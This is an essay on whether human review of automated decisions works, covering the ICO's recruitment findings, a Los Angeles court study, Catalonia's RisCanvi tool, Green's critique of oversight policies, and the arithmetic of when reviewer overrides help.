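Reviewers can't correct a machine's output if they don't examine it. Between March 2025 and January 2026, Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, talked to more than 30 employers about their use of automated hiring tools. Its report, *Recruitment rewired*, concludes that many were probably making solely automated decisions without the safeguards the law requires. Most of them believed their software only supported decisions, telling the regulator that a manager looked at the scores and chose who went through.

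The ICO's chapter *Meaningful human involvement* includes a case study in which software rates job applicants green, amber or red. The manager is trained to review all of them, but she studies the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The successful applicants therefore get a human decision, but the ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated. It wants employers either to review every candidate properly or to provide the safeguards for automated decisions.

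Managers who review in this way catch only one kind of mistake. Suppose the software wrongly rates 60 strong applicants red and 40 weak ones green. A manager who studies the green files might catch all 40 weak applicants but will miss all 60 strong ones. The employer may be satisfied because it hires good people, but her review doesn't help the applicants the rule is meant to protect.

The employers volunteered, and the regulator stresses that this wasn't an audit or investigation. It doesn't say how many employers fell short, and it didn't test whether the red ratings were accurate. The volunteers may well have been more confident in their practices than other companies, so practices elsewhere could be worse. By the end of March, 16 companies had acted on the regulator's recommendations, according to MLex's trade press report *UK companies told to review use of automated decision-making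 in recruitment* (2026).

### Approvals in bulk

Court records in Los Angeles show that reviewers with too little time can miss defects. Worledge and colleagues randomly sampled 92 requests for default judgment from companies that buy debts. The court had granted all 92, although six had defects that should have stopped them, such as a missing document or a debt too old to sue over. The court's lawyers spend about four minutes on each case and are supposed to check more than a dozen requirements, which leaves less than 20 seconds for each.

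These requests came from creditors, not machines, so automation bias can't explain the approvals, but the workload probably can. The law students who worked without AI had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, and they rejected eight of the 11 seriously defective cases they saw. They also wrongly rejected about 18% of the sound cases, so stricter review isn't necessarily better. With the assistant, the students rejected nine of the 11 defective cases and about 9% of the sound ones.

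RisCanvi, software used in prisons in Catalonia, Spain, estimates how likely prisoners are to reoffend, and an official confirms or changes each estimate. Agudo and colleagues cite press reporting that officials disagreed with it only 3.2% of the time, and an official report that only 18% of the prisoners it rated high-risk went on to reoffend. "High risk" may just mean much riskier than average, and a group can deserve that rating even if most of its members never reoffend, so the 18% figure does not by itself show that officials approved many mistakes.

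An official can confirm an estimate alone but needs a second person's approval to change it, so disagreeing creates extra work for both of them. A government that wants to know whether its reviewers are thinking for themselves should first check how much extra work its rules create for those who disagree.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen required that a person keep discretion over the decision, and seven called for "meaningful" involvement.

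Green first objects that most research suggests people can't do what these policies expect. They defer to bad advice and override good advice, and training reduces automation bias without removing it. Part of the reason is that a government usually adopts software because it predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to check it, which is harder than making the prediction themselves.

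Some guidance warns that if reviewers agree with the software too often, regulators may treat the decisions as solely automated. Green points out that this guidance assumes overrides improve decisions. The break-even condition shows why that assumption is risky. In the example of 1,000 benefit claims, the reviewer who made 100 reversals made the decisions worse overall, while the one who made 70 improved them. A manager who tells reviewers to disagree more often may only lead them to spoil more decisions.

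Green's second objection is that a reviewer makes a bad system look acceptable. Police in Detroit arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The companies behind the software blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who chose to buy and use such a system should answer for it. He sees a similar evasion in the Wisconsin ruling on Eric Loomis's sentence, which allowed the judge to see a risk score on the ground that it hadn't changed the outcome. Showing judges the score is pointless if it may not affect any sentence, because it can only improve sentences by changing some of them.

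Green would replace this reliance on individual reviewers with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to publish a report justifying its use, with evidence that any planned human review works. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, similarly requires its city council to discuss and approve surveillance technology before city departments can use it. Green would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by the police. For the rest, the role of software would depend on how reliable it is and how much the decision calls for judgment about individual circumstances.

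| | Little discretion needed | Much discretion needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable algorithm | Mostly or only the algorithm | Mostly or only people, using the algorithm if research shows that it helps |
| Unreliable algorithm | Mostly or only people, using the algorithm if research shows that it helps | Only people |

The evidence would come first from laboratory tests on laypeople, then from tests on the staff who will use the system, and finally from monitoring once it is running. The Los Angeles trial roughly matches the first stage, and its researchers next want to run a more realistic test at the court. Good results there would meet Green's demand for evidence better than any rule that only requires a lawyer to sign off.

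The proposal's weakness is that it tests algorithms much more strictly than people. Human decision-making is the default in three of the four boxes, and nobody has to prove that it works. In the Los Angeles court, people made the decisions and granted every request in the sample. Voters would have a fairer choice if the agency had to publish its current error rate beside the algorithm's. Requiring public approval could also block a tool that works, if voters dislike software more than they dislike mistakes. But his central demand seems right to me. A government that claims its reviewers will catch errors should have to show that they do, and most of the policies he read offer no evidence.

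### Purposes other than accuracy

Defenders of human review can reply that error counts leave out much of its purpose, since reviewers may also be there to listen, give reasons or take responsibility.

Even as a safeguard, a reviewer can be worth having when most of her interventions are mistakes. Suppose an operator at a chemical plant wrongly shuts down an automated process once a month, losing an hour's production each time, and prevents one explosion in ten years. He is wrong 120 times for every time he is right, but the plant should still keep him. Weighting errors by the harm they do, which lowered the bar for Huq's reviewer of housing claims, also changes the break-even condition. If a missed error does k times as much harm as a wrongful reversal, the condition becomes k·c·e > r·(1−e), and the reviewer who catches 40 errors and reverses 60 correct decisions is worth having whenever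 k is more than 1.5.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* distinguishes between a person who can only stop the system, one who makes the final choice, and one who works with the system throughout. A route planner, for example, might let a driver only accept or reject a route, pick one of several, or help plan the trip from the start. The paper treats the power to stop the system as a crucial safety role, although it adds nothing to the quality of the route. It also warns that a person with only that power is especially prone to automation bias, fatigue and a lack of courage to use it.

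The reply helps less where lawmakers have given safety or accuracy as their reason for requiring human review. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act, it described human oversight, along with other measures, as "strictly necessary" to reduce risks to safety and fundamental rights, and evidence about errors bears directly on that claim. A reviewer who doesn't examine the case doesn't serve the other purposes either. The manager who glances at a red rating hasn't listened to the applicant and couldn't give her a reason beyond the score. An employer that wanted applicants to feel heard could offer each rejected one a ten-minute call with someone able to reopen the file, and ask afterward whether it helped.
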